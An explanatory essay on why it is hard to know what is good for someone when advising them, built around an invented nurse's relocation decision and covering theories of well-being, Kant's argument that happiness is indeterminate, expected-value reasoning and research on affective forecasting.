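# Why it is hard to know what is good for someone when advising them

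## What an adviser has to know

Well-being, which philosophers also call welfare, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what it consists in. Anyone who advises another person about a job, a treatment or a marriage needs some idea of what would make that person's life go better. So does anyone who decides for someone else, such as a parent, a guardian or the doctor of an unconscious patient. Most of these people manage without a theory. But the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant held that no one can determine with certainty what would make a person happy, not even that person, and philosophers still have no agreed account of well-being that they could use to answer him.

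In an invented example, Mara, a 41-year-old nurse, is offered a management post 500 km away at 40% more pay. Her father and closest friends live near her current home. She says she wants the post, and she asks an adviser whether to take it.

### What "good for" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as whatever is ultimately good for a person. The word "for" is essential to this definition. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. What is good for a person also differs from what is good for the world. Heathwood (2014) points out in *Subjective theories of well-being* that the world might be a better place if wicked people were badly off, but being badly off would hardly be better for them.

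Money is the easiest thing to confuse with well-being in Mara's case. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* gives wealth as its example of something valuable only as a means. If the extra 40% pays for a shorter working week or a flat with a garden, the raise does Mara good through those things (which may themselves be good only for what they lead to). If rent in the new city takes up all of it, the raise does her no good. An adviser who lists "more pay" as an advantage, and then adds the holidays it would buy, has counted one advantage twice.

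An adviser needs to know both what well-being is and what affects it. Samuel Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, compares these two questions to "what is health?" and "is smoking bad for your health?". Philosophers of well-being mostly work on the first kind. The second depends largely on evidence about causes, and an adviser can't learn from philosophy what rents are like in the new city.

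Happiness, in ordinary speech, is a feeling of contentment that comes and goes. Mara may be elated in the week the offer arrives and miserable in her first month away, but neither mood determines how well her life is going. A person's well-being at a given moment can also differ from their well-being across a whole life. Some philosophers think the order of events matters too, so that a life that begins badly and improves is better than one that begins well and declines, even if both contain the same amount of good. An adviser who agreed would have to consider when Mara's good years would come as well as how many she would have.

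Psychologists often measure happiness by asking people how content or satisfied they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many researchers and participants in these studies seem to assume that a person's life goes well to the extent that they are content with it. This theory of well-being is disputed. An adviser who treats happiness survey results as measures of what is good for people has adopted the theory without noticing.

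What is morally good also differs from what is good for a person. Suppose that Mara's father will soon need care. Staying near him may be both the decent thing to do and good for her, but one does not follow from the other. Heathwood thinks we can easily imagine a morally upright life that does not benefit the person living it. He adds that even if some argument proved that virtue always benefits the virtuous person, being moral and having a life that is good for you would still be different things. Mara has asked only whether to take the post. Her adviser should find out whether she wants to know what would be best for her, what she owes her father, or both, since people asking for advice rarely separate the two.

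### Three families of theory

The usual classification has three headings and comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonism is the theory that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In its simplest form, which Jeremy Bentham defended in the eighteenth century, longer and more intense pleasures count for more. A hedonist adviser wants to know how Mara's days would feel in each city, for as long as the choice affects them.

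Desire theories hold that well-being is getting what one wants. The person need not feel fulfilled, or even learn that the desire has come true. On the version Parfit discusses most, someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off if a friend deceives him, even if he never finds out. Many desire theorists hold an informed-desire theory, which counts only what a person would want if fully informed and thinking clearly. On that theory, an adviser can start from Mara's statement that she wants the post, but must then work out whether she would still want it under those conditions.

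Objective list theories hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include betrayal and the loss of liberty or dignity. An adviser with such a list would consider what opportunities for friendship and achievement each city offers Mara, as well as how she feels about each city.

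All three theories have well-known problems. Pleasure can rest on illusion, people want pointless things, and an item on a list may not appeal to a particular person. Parfit ended with a composite view on which what is good for someone is to engage in worthwhile activities while strongly wanting to. Philosophers now call this a hybrid theory.

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, calls the classification orthodox and thinks it close to exhaustive if each heading is read broadly, though he allows that it may leave out theories on which well-being consists in realising one's values. Clark objects that the objective list heading collects whatever does not fit elsewhere, and that Parfit has no place for the view that well-being is satisfaction with one's life, provided the satisfaction does not rest on basic mistakes about that life. Plant (2020),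 in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, argues that theories of life satisfaction are really desire theories about one's life as a whole. If he is right, the classification already covers them. The rough division is good enough for an adviser because each heading points to different evidence: how Mara feels, what she wants, and what her life contains.

An adviser also often doesn't need to know which theory is true. The things on objective lists tend to be things that people want and enjoy, so for most people, as Heathwood notes, subjective and objective theories agree on how well their lives are going and differ only in explaining why. Some acts are harmful on every theory. If the adviser learned that the new employer was about to go bankrupt, she could warn Mara without first deciding between the theories.

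This agreement helps less with Mara's actual choice. Friendship and achievement are both on the usual lists, and Mara very likely wants and enjoys both. Each option therefore has something good about it on every theory, but she still has to give up some friendship or some achievement to get more of the other. Theories that agree about how her life is going now may also disagree about which of two future lives would be better, particularly if one would be more pleasant and the other would give her more of what she wants.

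### Subjective and objective accounts

An older question, which goes back to Socrates, underlies the three headings. Do we want friendship, knowledge and the rest because they are good for us, or are they good for us because we want them? Roughly, objectivists give the first answer and subjectivists the second.

Heathwood makes this precise with the idea of a pro-attitude, which is any attitude of favouring something: wanting it, liking it, valuing it, having it as a goal. A theory is subjective, on his definition, if it implies that a thing is intrinsically good for someone only when one of two conditions holds:

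- she has a pro-attitude towards it, or
- it itself involves a pro-attitude of hers towards something.

The alternative condition is included because a theory on which happiness is the good should count as subjective. Mara might be very happy about her job without ever thinking about her own happiness, so she would have no attitude towards that happiness. But her happiness is itself a favourable attitude towards the job.

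A good is not subjective just because it is a state of mind. Knowledge is at least partly a state of mind, but a person can know a great deal about insects and not care at all that she knows it. If the knowledge is good for her anyway, it is an objective good.

Whether hedonism is an objective or a subjective theory depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a single distinctive sensation, like an itch, a person could in principle be indifferent to it, and a theory that called it good for her anyway would be objective. If pleasure consists in liking or wanting an experience while one has it, hedonism is subjective. Parfit took the second view of pleasure, arguing that quenching a fierce thirst and knowing that one's child is happy have no common quality except that we want them as they happen.

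Plant uses "subjective" more narrowly, for theories on which individuals decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. Hedonism is not subjective in this sense, since hedonists think pleasure is what counts for Mara whether or not she agrees. Clark would drop the word altogether because, he says, people use it for four separate claims: that well-being is a state of mind, that the person cannot be wrong about it, that it is up to her, and that nobody else may interfere with it.

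His complaint is fair, but advisers need some word for the contrast, and a broad definition suits them best. On this definition, an account is subjective if a person's own feelings, desires or judgements determine what is good for her. This covers both hedonism and desire theories, and it leaves open whether the person knows her own good. Mara's future feelings may determine whether the move is good for her, but she may predict them badly. On an informed-desire theory, what is good for her depends on what she would want if she knew more, and she cannot observe that directly either.

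### From theory to advice

An adviser who had settled on a theory would still be a long way from an answer. The work falls into four steps.

1. Say what is good for Mara. This might be pleasure, or what she wants, or a list that includes friendship and the use of her abilities.
2. Predict what each option will bring. How often would she see her father? Would she miss working with patients once she managed other nurses? Would she make friends in the new city?
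3. Weigh the results. More authority at work and fewer evenings with old friends have to go into one comparison if the adviser is to say which option would most advance Mara's well-being, that is, which is in her best interests.
4. Decide what to do with the conclusion. The adviser can lay out her view and leave it there, or try to persuade Mara, or act (by ringing the employer, say, or asking Mara's father to object).

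What the adviser has to predict depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist must predict feelings, which is a psychological question. An objective list theorist can get further with plain facts, such as how many colleagues Mara would have, but then faces a harder comparison, because the items on the list have no common unit. Heathwood gives this as one reason some philosophers prefer theories with a single basic good.

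### Indeterminacy, ignorance and authority

Three different problems can keep an adviser from knowing what is good for someone, and people tend to treat them as one when they say that nobody can know what is best for somebody else.

There may be no fact about what is best. In 1998 the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon wrote that success in one's rational aims and good personal relations both belong to well-being, but he doubted that any theory would ever explain how to compare them, because so much depends on context. If no such comparison exists, there may be no answer to whether the post or her friends would be better for Mara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we can weigh such goods against one another, and gives the example of a highly paid job many miles from one's friends and family. People do make that choice, but the example alone doesn't show whether they discover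 the right weights or simply pick one side.

Parfit gives another reason for the same suspicion. Someone stays home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party and never regrets it, but he would not have regretted going to the party either. On some theories, neither evening is then better for him. Parfit finds this implausible when the preferences differ much in strength. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading the play was better for him. Mara, too, might be glad of either life but more glad of one, so her contentment five years after the move would not by itself show that the adviser had been right to recommend it.

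Ignorance is the more common obstacle. Here there is a fact about which option is better for Mara, but the adviser does not know it. The adviser can easily get some of the missing information by visiting the city or talking to whoever held the post before. Other information, such as how her father's health will be in six years, is hard to get even with great effort. The adviser may also be unsure which theory of well-being is correct, and learning more about the city will not settle that. Still, advisers can often reduce their ignorance. It would be a mistake to keep collecting information about a comparison that has no answer, but a worse one to tell Mara that "there is no right answer" without having found out what the job involves.

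Even an adviser who knows what would be best for Mara may have no right to bring it about. Clark illustrates this distinction with two examples. The fact that I ought not to steal your cigarettes doesn't show whether they harm you, and I have the right to manage my own pension even though a financial adviser knows far more about pensions than I do. To justify making Mara do what is better for her, an adviser would also need an account of what people may do to one another, a view of what else is at stake (her autonomy, for instance), and some reason to think that interference would work. A theory of well-being provides none of these, so one can consistently hold that Mara is quite mistaken about her own good and that nobody may override her choice.

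The reverse inference also fails, because Mara can have the right to decide without being an expert on the results. Clark accepts that people often know and care about themselves, and he counts this as one of several practical reasons to leave them in charge. The limits on the adviser are fairly clear in Mara's case. She is a competent adult who asked for an opinion, so the adviser may tell her frankly that the move looks like a mistake, but may not ring the employer to turn down the job.

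## Kant's argument that the problem cannot be solved

Kant made his claim about happiness in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a short book in which he looks for the supreme principle of morality. He argued that the pursuit of happiness cannot supply that principle, partly because he doubted that people can know what would make them happy. He explains these doubts in a few pages of the second section (4:415–419 in the standard numbering of Kant's works).

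A person is happy in Kant's sense only if she gets everything she is inclined to want over her whole life, so passing contentment is not enough. An inclination is a desire that comes from feeling rather than from reason. Lueck (2023), in *Review of Happiness in Kant's Practical Philosophy*, notes that Kant left only brief remarks on happiness scattered through his works, so any reconstruction of his argument has to draw on several books.

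### Rules, counsels and commands

Kant calls a statement of what someone ought to do an imperative, and he sorts imperatives by how they bind us. Rules of skill tell people how to reach an end they may or may not have. A doctor who wants to cure a patient and a poisoner who wants to kill him both need such rules, and Kant regards both sets as equally good purely as means. Parents do not know which ends their children will have later, so they have them learn many skills. Kant complains that parents commonly neglect to teach their children to judge which ends are worth having.

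Commands of morality bind people whatever they want. Nobody may make a promise she intends to break, even if breaking it would pay.

Counsels of prudence concern the means to one's own happiness. Kant thinks every human being by nature wants to be happy. Mara therefore cannot dismiss a counsel of prudence by saying that she doesn't care about happiness, as she could dismiss a rule for baking bread if she didn't want any. But a counsel still recommends an action only as a means to something else, and it holds for her only if she counts what it would bring her as part of her happiness.

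To explain why prudence gives only counsels, Kant starts with rules of skill. Whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in her power, so far as she is rational. His example is bisecting a line by drawing two intersecting arcs from its endpoints. It takes geometry to show that this works, but someone who knows it is the only way, and who fully wants to bisect the line, would be irrational not to draw the arcs. Kant says prudence would work in exactly the same way if we had a determinate concept of happiness. If Mara's happiness were as definite as the midpoint of a line, and only the management post could produce it, reason would require her to take the post.

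### The argument in steps

Kant thinks that happiness is nothing like the midpoint of a line. His argument can go into seven steps:

1. Every human being wants to be happy.
2. To be happy is to have the greatest possible well-being, as a whole, now and in every future condition.
3. People learn only from experience what contributes to their well-being.
4. No finite being can foresee everything that would follow from getting what it wishes for.
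5. So nobody can say definitely and consistently what she really wants in wanting to be happy, or be certain which actions would bring it about.
6. Reason can command an action as a means only if the action is certain to be the means to that end.
7. So reason cannot command any action for the sake of happiness. It can only advise people to do what has usually worked.

Kant concludes that the problem of determining "certainly and universally" which action will promote a rational being's happiness is "fully insoluble". Orr's translation of the same book, *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals*, has "completely insoluble", and the phrase also appears as "completely unsolvable", but the difference in wording does not affect his argument.

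The second step is the more demanding one. Mara knows from experience that she likes working with patients and that she sleeps badly after night shifts. But she has experienced only parts of her life, not the whole of it, let alone the best life open to her. Kant calls happiness an ideal of imagination rather than of reason. We cannot work out what it consists of by reason alone, as we can the properties of a triangle, so each of us has to imagine it from whatever we have experienced.

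Kant supports the fourth step with examples. Someone who wants riches may bring worry, envy and intrigue on himself. Someone who wants knowledge may only see more sharply the unavoidable evils he would otherwise not have noticed. A long life might turn out to be a long misery. Even health could harm him, because bodily discomfort has often kept people from excesses that perfect health would have allowed. Kant says a person would have to be omniscient to know what would truly make him happy.

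These examples are enough to refute the claim that riches are certain to make someone happy, since a single unhappy rich man would refute it. They do not show that riches usually disappoint, because Kant does not say how often any of this happens. He can therefore consistently accept that some advice is good. His own modest list consists of diet, frugality, politeness and restraint, which he says experience shows do most for people's welfare on average.

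How cautious Kant meant to be is a matter of interpretation. Forman, in *Kant's Moderate Cynicism and the Harmony between Virtue and Worldly Happiness*, thinks Kant meant not only that wealth and health are fallible means to happiness, but that reason does not even counsel us to pursue them. The goals on Kant's list assume as little as possible about how the world will go, and they mostly ask people to change their attitudes rather than their circumstances. This reading fits frugality and restraint well, but it fits diet less well, since people usually watch their diet to stay healthy.

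Forman has better evidence in Kant's other writings on desire. Kant says in passing that knowledge might burden a person with new needs. He develops the idea in an essay on the beginnings of human history, where early humans use reason and imagination to compare new foods with the ones instinct drew them to, and so acquire desires that end in a taste for luxury. In his book on religion he adds that people judge themselves happy or unhappy only in comparison with others. If that is right, Mara's 40% raise may do less for her than she expects, because as a manager she will start comparing her salary with those of other managers and want more, even though she got exactly what she asked for.

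### Would omniscience be enough?

Kant's argument contains two difficulties. People do not know what their choices will lead to, and the concept of happiness is indeterminate, so they do not know exactly what they are aiming at. Kant presents the limits of experience as the cause of the indeterminacy, but either difficulty can occur without the other. A man who wants to live to ninety has a definite aim and may have no idea how to achieve it. A woman who wants "a good life" might know everything that would follow from each of her options and still be unable to say which is the good life.

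Kant makes this indeterminacy plainer in a later book, *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he writes that happiness is only "a general name" for whatever moves each person to act. What a person counts as her happiness depends on her own feelings of pleasure and pain, and it changes as her needs change. Advisers might therefore all agree that Mara should do what makes her happy without telling her what that is.

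An omniscient adviser would have perfect foresight, but whether she could also overcome the indeterminacy depends on what Kant means by happiness. According to Pinheiro Walla's thesis *The Concept of Happiness in Kant's Moral, Legal and Political Philosophy*, Kant gives different and apparently incompatible definitions of it.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant defines happiness as a person's awareness that her life is pleasant, without interruption, for as long as she exists. He also holds that pleasures differ only in amount. In his examples, a man may return a book unread, though he will never see it again, so as not to miss a hunt, or leave in the middle of a fine speech so as not to be late for dinner. Kant argues that the man could compare such different things only by asking how much pleasure each would give him, for how long and how easily. In the same way, someone who wants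 gold to spend doesn't care whether it came from a mountain or a river. If Kant is right, an omniscient adviser could compare the pleasure in Mara's two possible lives and tell her which contained more, or that they contained the same amount.

The result is different if happiness is the satisfaction of all one's inclinations. Inclinations conflict, and Kant says in the *Groundwork* that the pursuit of happiness greatly interferes with some of them. Mara cannot both drop in on her father every evening and run a department 500 km away. An omniscient adviser would know how strongly Mara would feel each desire at every moment of either life. But the adviser would still need a rule for weighing one desire against another, and Mara's present desires against those she would acquire as a manager, and Kant gives no such rule.

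Forman explains that, for Kant, nobody can say what she really wants because we are not omniscient. We would have to know which inclinations to satisfy, and in which order, to reach maximum happiness. But Forman also sees no reason to think that the elements of happiness could ever fit together into a single whole. If they could not, even an omniscient being would have no maximum to know about. Kant says that a person would need omniscience to determine what will make her happy, but he never says that omniscience would be enough. He argues for the limits of foresight with examples, whereas he asserts that the concept of happiness is indeterminate and leaves unclear how much of that indeterminacy would remain if a person knew everything.

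### What the argument leaves standing

The words "certainly and universally" limit the conclusion a good deal. Few advisers claim certainty, and hardly any need a rule that holds for all rational beings. Mara's adviser only has to say something useful to one nurse about one job. Kant accepts in *The Critique of Practical Reason* that experience can supply general rules that fit most cases, and an adviser can make do with those.

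Some of his other remarks are gloomier. In the same book he says that what brings true and lasting advantage over the whole of one's existence is "always veiled in impenetrable obscurity", and that even applying practical rules tolerably takes much prudence, because one has to make the right exceptions. He adds that people can seldom achieve happiness even with regard to a single purpose. But in each of these remarks he is comparing prudence with duty, which he thinks anyone can see. In the *Groundwork* he imagines a man in difficulties who is tempted to make a promise he does not mean to keep. The man can find out whether the lie is right just by asking whether he could want everyone to do the same, but to find out whether it is prudent he must estimate how much trouble he would face later if people stopped trusting him. Kant had a reason to sharpen this contrast. At most it shows that it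 is harder to know what is prudent than what is right, and some answers about what is prudent can still be better than others.

Kant could keep his moral philosophy even if psychologists one day learned to predict happiness perfectly. He argues that even if all finite rational beings agreed completely about what gives them pleasure and how to get it, the pursuit of happiness would still not be a moral law, because their agreement would be an accident. An adviser can therefore accept his ethics and still try to predict what will make someone happy.

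A rule that works on average can fail for a particular person. Frugality may improve most lives, but Mara may already be so careful with money that she never takes a holiday. An adviser who relies on averages has to ask how Mara differs from the people the averages came from, and whether she cares about what the rule would get her.

### The reply from probability

People who lack certainty can still compare risks. The usual method is to calculate the expected value of each option and choose the option with the highest. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

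Suppose the move has a 60% chance of going well for Mara, which would be worth 10 on some scale of well-being, and a 40% chance of going badly, which would be worth −5. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If staying is worth 3 for certain, an adviser using this method would recommend the move, despite the 40% chance that it will leave her worse off. A rough estimate of the chance of success may be enough, because with these values the move has the higher expected value whenever that chance is above about 53%.

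The method also doesn't require the maximum in Kant's second step. Mara wants to know which of two lives would be better for her, and a person can tell which of two hills is higher without knowing which is the highest in the country. Kant says that the consequences of an action form an infinite series, but only those within Mara's life can affect how happy it is, and only those that differ between the two options matter to her choice.

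This is a good answer to the problem of foresight but not to the problem of indeterminacy, because using the numbers 10, −5 and 3 assumes that Mara's goods have definite values on a common scale. Suppose she can't say whether success in the new city would be worth 10 to her or only 6. At 6, the expected value of the move drops to 1.6, and by this method she should stay. Better information about the job or the city might not help, since she is uncertain how much success there would matter to her.

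The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick worked out a method of this kind, which he called empirical hedonism, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). The person imagines the series of feelings that each course of action would probably bring, judges from experience which contains the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, and chooses that one. She should discount a pleasure in proportion to its uncertainty, but not merely because it is far off. Sidgwick gets his common scale by assuming that pleasure is what counts, so his method depends on hedonism being correct.

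He also acknowledged that people apply it badly. Our memories of past pleasures are unreliable, our mood affects what we imagine, and what other people have enjoyed may not suit us. He admitted that he still made and relied on such comparisons, as most advisers seem to do, though he thought it highly desirable to supplement them with some other method.

Forman describes a similar calculation, in which someone weighs the size and likelihood of a reward against the toil, the anxiety and the risk of disappointment. He points out that by this calculation it would be irrationally timid to want only what one can control. Yet Forman's Kant leans towards wanting less, because he thinks people greatly overestimate how much control they have over their circumstances. Forman calls the resulting advice a moderate Cynicism, after the ancient Greek school that prized simplicity, because it tells people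 to be willing to do without luxuries but not to make a point of refusing them. On this reading, Kant's disagreement with Sidgwick is largely about how often people's plans for happiness work out. Kant could not settle that empirical question by reflection alone, though psychologists have since tested how well people foresee their own feelings.

### The man with gout

Kant applies his view of happiness to a single decision near the beginning of the *Groundwork*. A man with gout can eat and drink what he likes and put up with the pain, or he can give up these pleasures for the sake of his health. Kant thinks the man could reasonably choose the pleasures. They are definite, and he knows when he will have them, whereas the happiness that is supposed to lie in health is a "wavering idea", and his hopes for it may be groundless. If he indulges, then by his own reckoning he has at least not given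 up a present enjoyment for nothing. Pinheiro Walla concludes more generally in a thesis that, because happiness is indeterminate, it is not always irrational to choose short-term satisfaction over long-term happiness.

A doctor could answer part of this by telling the man how often patients like him have attacks and how much a change of diet usually reduces them, so the benefits of health need not remain a vague hope. If he treats an uncertain benefit as worth nothing, he is making a mistake that Sidgwick's method would correct. But the doctor cannot learn from her records how many good dinners a month without pain is worth to him. If he understands the figures and still prefers the dinners, she has no medical grounds for calling him irrational.

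Kant also answers that the man has a duty to look after his happiness even when he has no inclination to. The duty is usually indirect. People who are discontented, with many worries and unmet needs, are more easily tempted to neglect their duties, so they ought to keep themselves reasonably happy to guard against this. Pinheiro Walla argues that the duty becomes direct in a case like this one, because the man with gout lacks the inclination that leads most people to protect their health, and duty is the only motive he has left. A doctor who took this view could tell him that he ought to change his diet, but she would be telling him what he owes to himself rather than advising him about how to be happy.

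Passages like this have led some interpreters to think that Kant has little interest in what suits a particular person. Jens Timmermann (2006) describes the Kantian theory of the good human life as highly objectivist and says there is nothing individual or personal about its ideal. This is a fair description of the aim, since for Kant the complete good includes both virtue and happiness, virtue is the supreme part, and a person ought to look after her own happiness for the sake of her morality. But people can need different things in order to behave well. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant warns that cruelty to animals dulls a person's sympathy and weakens a disposition useful to morality. It would follow that someone who slaughters animals for a living has to take more care of his sympathy than a clerk does. Likewise, Mara may become short with people when she is exhausted and another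 nurse when she is lonely, so the two would need different things even if both cared only about being good.

### Helping others on their own terms

Kant allows much more for individual differences when one person helps another. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he makes it a duty to promote the happiness of others, and he says that they decide what to count as part of it. A benefactor can't do someone good by forcing on him a gift that fits the benefactor's own idea of happiness. Kant makes an exception for young children and people who are insane. Someone else has to judge what is good for them, and whoever does so faces the same indeterminacy, as courts have found in custody cases.

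Kant tells us to follow other people's ideas of happiness when we help them, though he also argues in the *Groundwork* that nobody has a clear and reliable one. His reason is respect, not that people are the best judges of their own happiness, so the *Groundwork* argument does not count against him. People are entitled to set their own ends, and a helper who substitutes his own ends for theirs fails to respect this, even if his idea of their happiness is better.

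A helper can respect people without giving them everything they ask for. Kant says we may refuse others many things that they think will make them happy but we think will not, as long as they have no right to those things. Suppose Mara asks her adviser for a loan to cover her move. If the adviser is convinced that Mara will be miserable in the new city, the adviser may say so and decline. But she may not promise the loan and then withdraw it at the last minute to keep Mara at home for her own good.

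This still leaves the adviser working from an idea of happiness that Mara herself cannot fully state. The Kant scholar Allen Wood has suggested a principle of prudence that asks a person first to form a more determinate idea of her own happiness as a whole, using reason and imagination, and then to take the means to it. An adviser can help with the first step by asking Mara how often she pictures herself seeing her father, or what she imagines doing on an ordinary Tuesday as a manager. Her answers may change as she gives them, and the adviser may think some of them mistaken and tell her why, but on Kant's view Mara herself has to decide what her idea of happiness includes.

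## Advice based on how a person will feel

A hedonist adviser has a more definite task than Kant would give her. Mara doesn't have to settle what her idea of happiness includes, because only her pleasures and pains count. For each option, the adviser estimates the intensity of each pleasure and pain, multiplies it by how long it would last, and adds up the results, counting pains as negative. Mara should take the option with the higher total. Her salary, friends and father matter only for how they make her feel. If her father would be lonely without her, a hedonist asked only about Mara's good would count her guilt but not his loneliness.

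### Adding up Mara's feelings

Suppose the adviser asks Mara to score how she would feel, on average, in each of the next five years if she moved. Zero means she would feel the same as if she had stayed home. Mara expects the post to add 2 points a year and losing the company of her friends and father to subtract 1 point a year. Over five years, the total is 10 − 5 = +5, so the adviser recommends the move.

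But the pleasure of a new job may wear off. If it halves each year while Mara goes on missing people as much as ever, the sum looks like this:

| Year | Gain from the post | Loss of company | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 0.125 | −1 | −0.875 |
| Total | 3.875 | −5 | −1.125 |

The total is now about −1.1, so the adviser should recommend staying, even though Mara's forecast for the first year was correct. If the loss also halves each year, the total is about +1.9 and moving is better again. If the loss stays constant, moving is better only if each year's gain is at least about 65% of the previous year's. The adviser therefore needs to know how fast each feeling would fade, which Mara may never have thought about.

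Adding up feelings over time also has a consequence that many people reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soul choosing between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live for as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's theory, the oyster's life is better if it is long enough. J. S. Mill avoided this result by holding that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that people who have experienced both should judge which are better. Critics object that if the nobility of a pleasure adds to its value, then pleasantness is not all that makes pleasure good. The same arithmetic applies to Mara, because thirty years of slightly warmer evenings can outweigh five splendid years at work.

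### How well people forecast their feelings

Mara supplied the numbers, so the advice is only as reliable as her predictions of how she would feel, which psychologists call affective forecasts. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. Mara is therefore probably right that she would enjoy the authority and miss her friends. But she may be wrong about how strong either feeling would be and how long it would last, and her decision depends on both strength and duration.

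In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) studied forecasts about tenure, the permanent post that an American university grants or refuses an assistant professor after some years. They wrote to current assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin and to former ones considered for tenure there in the previous ten years. The 33 current assistant professors who replied predicted how happy they would be in general after each decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. Another 47 people who had received tenure and 20 who had not rated their current happiness on the same scale.

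| Time since decision | Outcome | Average forecast | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | Tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Up to 5 years | No tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6 to 10 years | Tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| 6 to 10 years | No tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points over the first five years, but the two groups differed by only about 0.5. Their forecasts for the later years were close to what people reported.

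Only seven of the people refused tenure were in the more recent group, far too few to show that refusal did them no lasting harm. The forecasts and the reports also came from different people. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the assistant professors who most dreaded refusal may have worked hardest to avoid it, so that those who were refused were disproportionately people who didn't much mind.

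Their next study avoided this problem by following the same people over time. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, had rated their happiness at 5.00 before the result and predicted it would be 4.07 a month after a defeat, but it was 5.33. They had also come to think better of the winner, George W. Bush, which they had not expected. The sample was small, and an election probably matters less to most people than their career, but self-selection can't explain this error.

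Gilbert and colleagues attribute part of the error to the "psychological immune system", their term for the ways people make the best of a bad result. Someone who doesn't get a job may decide that the interviewers were fools, or that she never really wanted it. People rarely foresee that they will do this. They have no need to do it after good events, so the theory predicts larger errors about bad events than about good ones. This fits the tenure and election studies and another on romantic relationships, in which the error was on average substantial for bad events and close to zero for good ones.

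If Mara resembles the people in these studies, she is more likely to have overestimated how long she would be lonely than how long she would enjoy the job, which counts against the gloomier of her two sums. But missing friends differs from a single setback because the feeling returns every free evening. In the relationship study, students who had been with a partner for more than six months were happier than single students (5.71 against 5.17), and the single students predicted almost exactly how happy people in relationships were. Cheerful people may find partners more easily, which could explain the difference, but the result is still a reason not to assume that Mara would soon get used to having less company.

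### A question that people misread

Part of the error may come from how psychologists ask about happiness. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time after it. Later they report their general happiness to a researcher who doesn't mention the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the first question to be about their feelings towards the event, so that their predictions and later reports are about different things.

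To test this, they asked students before the 2008 US presidential election how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. After he won, they asked some of the students how happy they were in general and the others how happy they were about his victory. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, had predicted very little happiness. Those asked about their general happiness were much happier than predicted, but those asked about the victory reported about as little happiness as they had predicted. Among supporters of both candidates, predictions had a correlation of .89 with feelings about the result but only .30 with general happiness.

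Levine and colleagues then asked other students how they had understood the question. About 75% of those who had predicted their happiness "in general" said they had thought of how they would feel when the election came to mind. In another study, about exam grades, the researchers first asked two short questions to clarify what they meant. Students no longer overestimated how happy a good or expected grade would make them, and their error about a disappointing grade shrank by two thirds.

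Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 studies. When people reported their general feelings some time after an event, their forecasts had been too extreme by 0.80 standard deviations, which is a large error. When they reported their feelings about the event itself after a delay, the error was 0.37, which might have been due to chance. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted them, miscoded others, and combined conditions meant to have opposite effects. After their corrections, the 0.37 became 0.53, which is unlikely to be due to chance. When people reported their feelings about an event immediately afterwards, Wilson and Gilbert found an error of 0.50, where Levine and colleagues had found almost none.

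Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, defended their coding and ran a new experiment to show how much timing matters. People who had read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death predicted how bad the full story would make them feel, averaging 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Others who read the full story averaged 4.33 immediately afterwards, but 2.93 if they first watched a neutral video for two minutes.

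The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their mood in general. A hedonist adviser needs to forecast Mara's general mood, because she will spend most of the next five years thinking about something other than her promotion. Their work also suggests that if the adviser asks "How happy would you be if you took the post?", Mara will probably answer how happy she would be *about* the post. The adviser could first ask how she would feel about the post, and then ask how she expects to feel on an ordinary Sunday afternoon in the new city.

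### Asking someone who has done it

Mara could also rely less on her imagination and ask people who already have such a job. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested how well this works for five-minute speed dates between students. According to Time magazine, each woman saw one of two things before her date. She saw either the man's photograph and a short profile, with details such as his age, height and favourite film, or a rating from 1 to 100 by another woman who had already had a date with him. She then predicted how much she would enjoy her own date.

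When women predicted how much they would enjoy a date, those who saw only a stranger's rating made errors about half as large as those who saw the man's profile, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger rather than guessing yourself*. The experiment was small, with eight men and 25 forecasts in the analysis, but the result was similar when 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them. Even so, three quarters of the women on the dates thought the profile would have led to a more accurate forecast.

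Gilbert's experiments don't support his sweeping conclusion, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is better "than knowing anything about the experience itself". The women knew a few facts about a man they had never met, while Mara knows a lot about hospitals and even more about her father. The rest of a person's life also affects how they feel about a five-minute date much less than how they feel about a move of 500 km.

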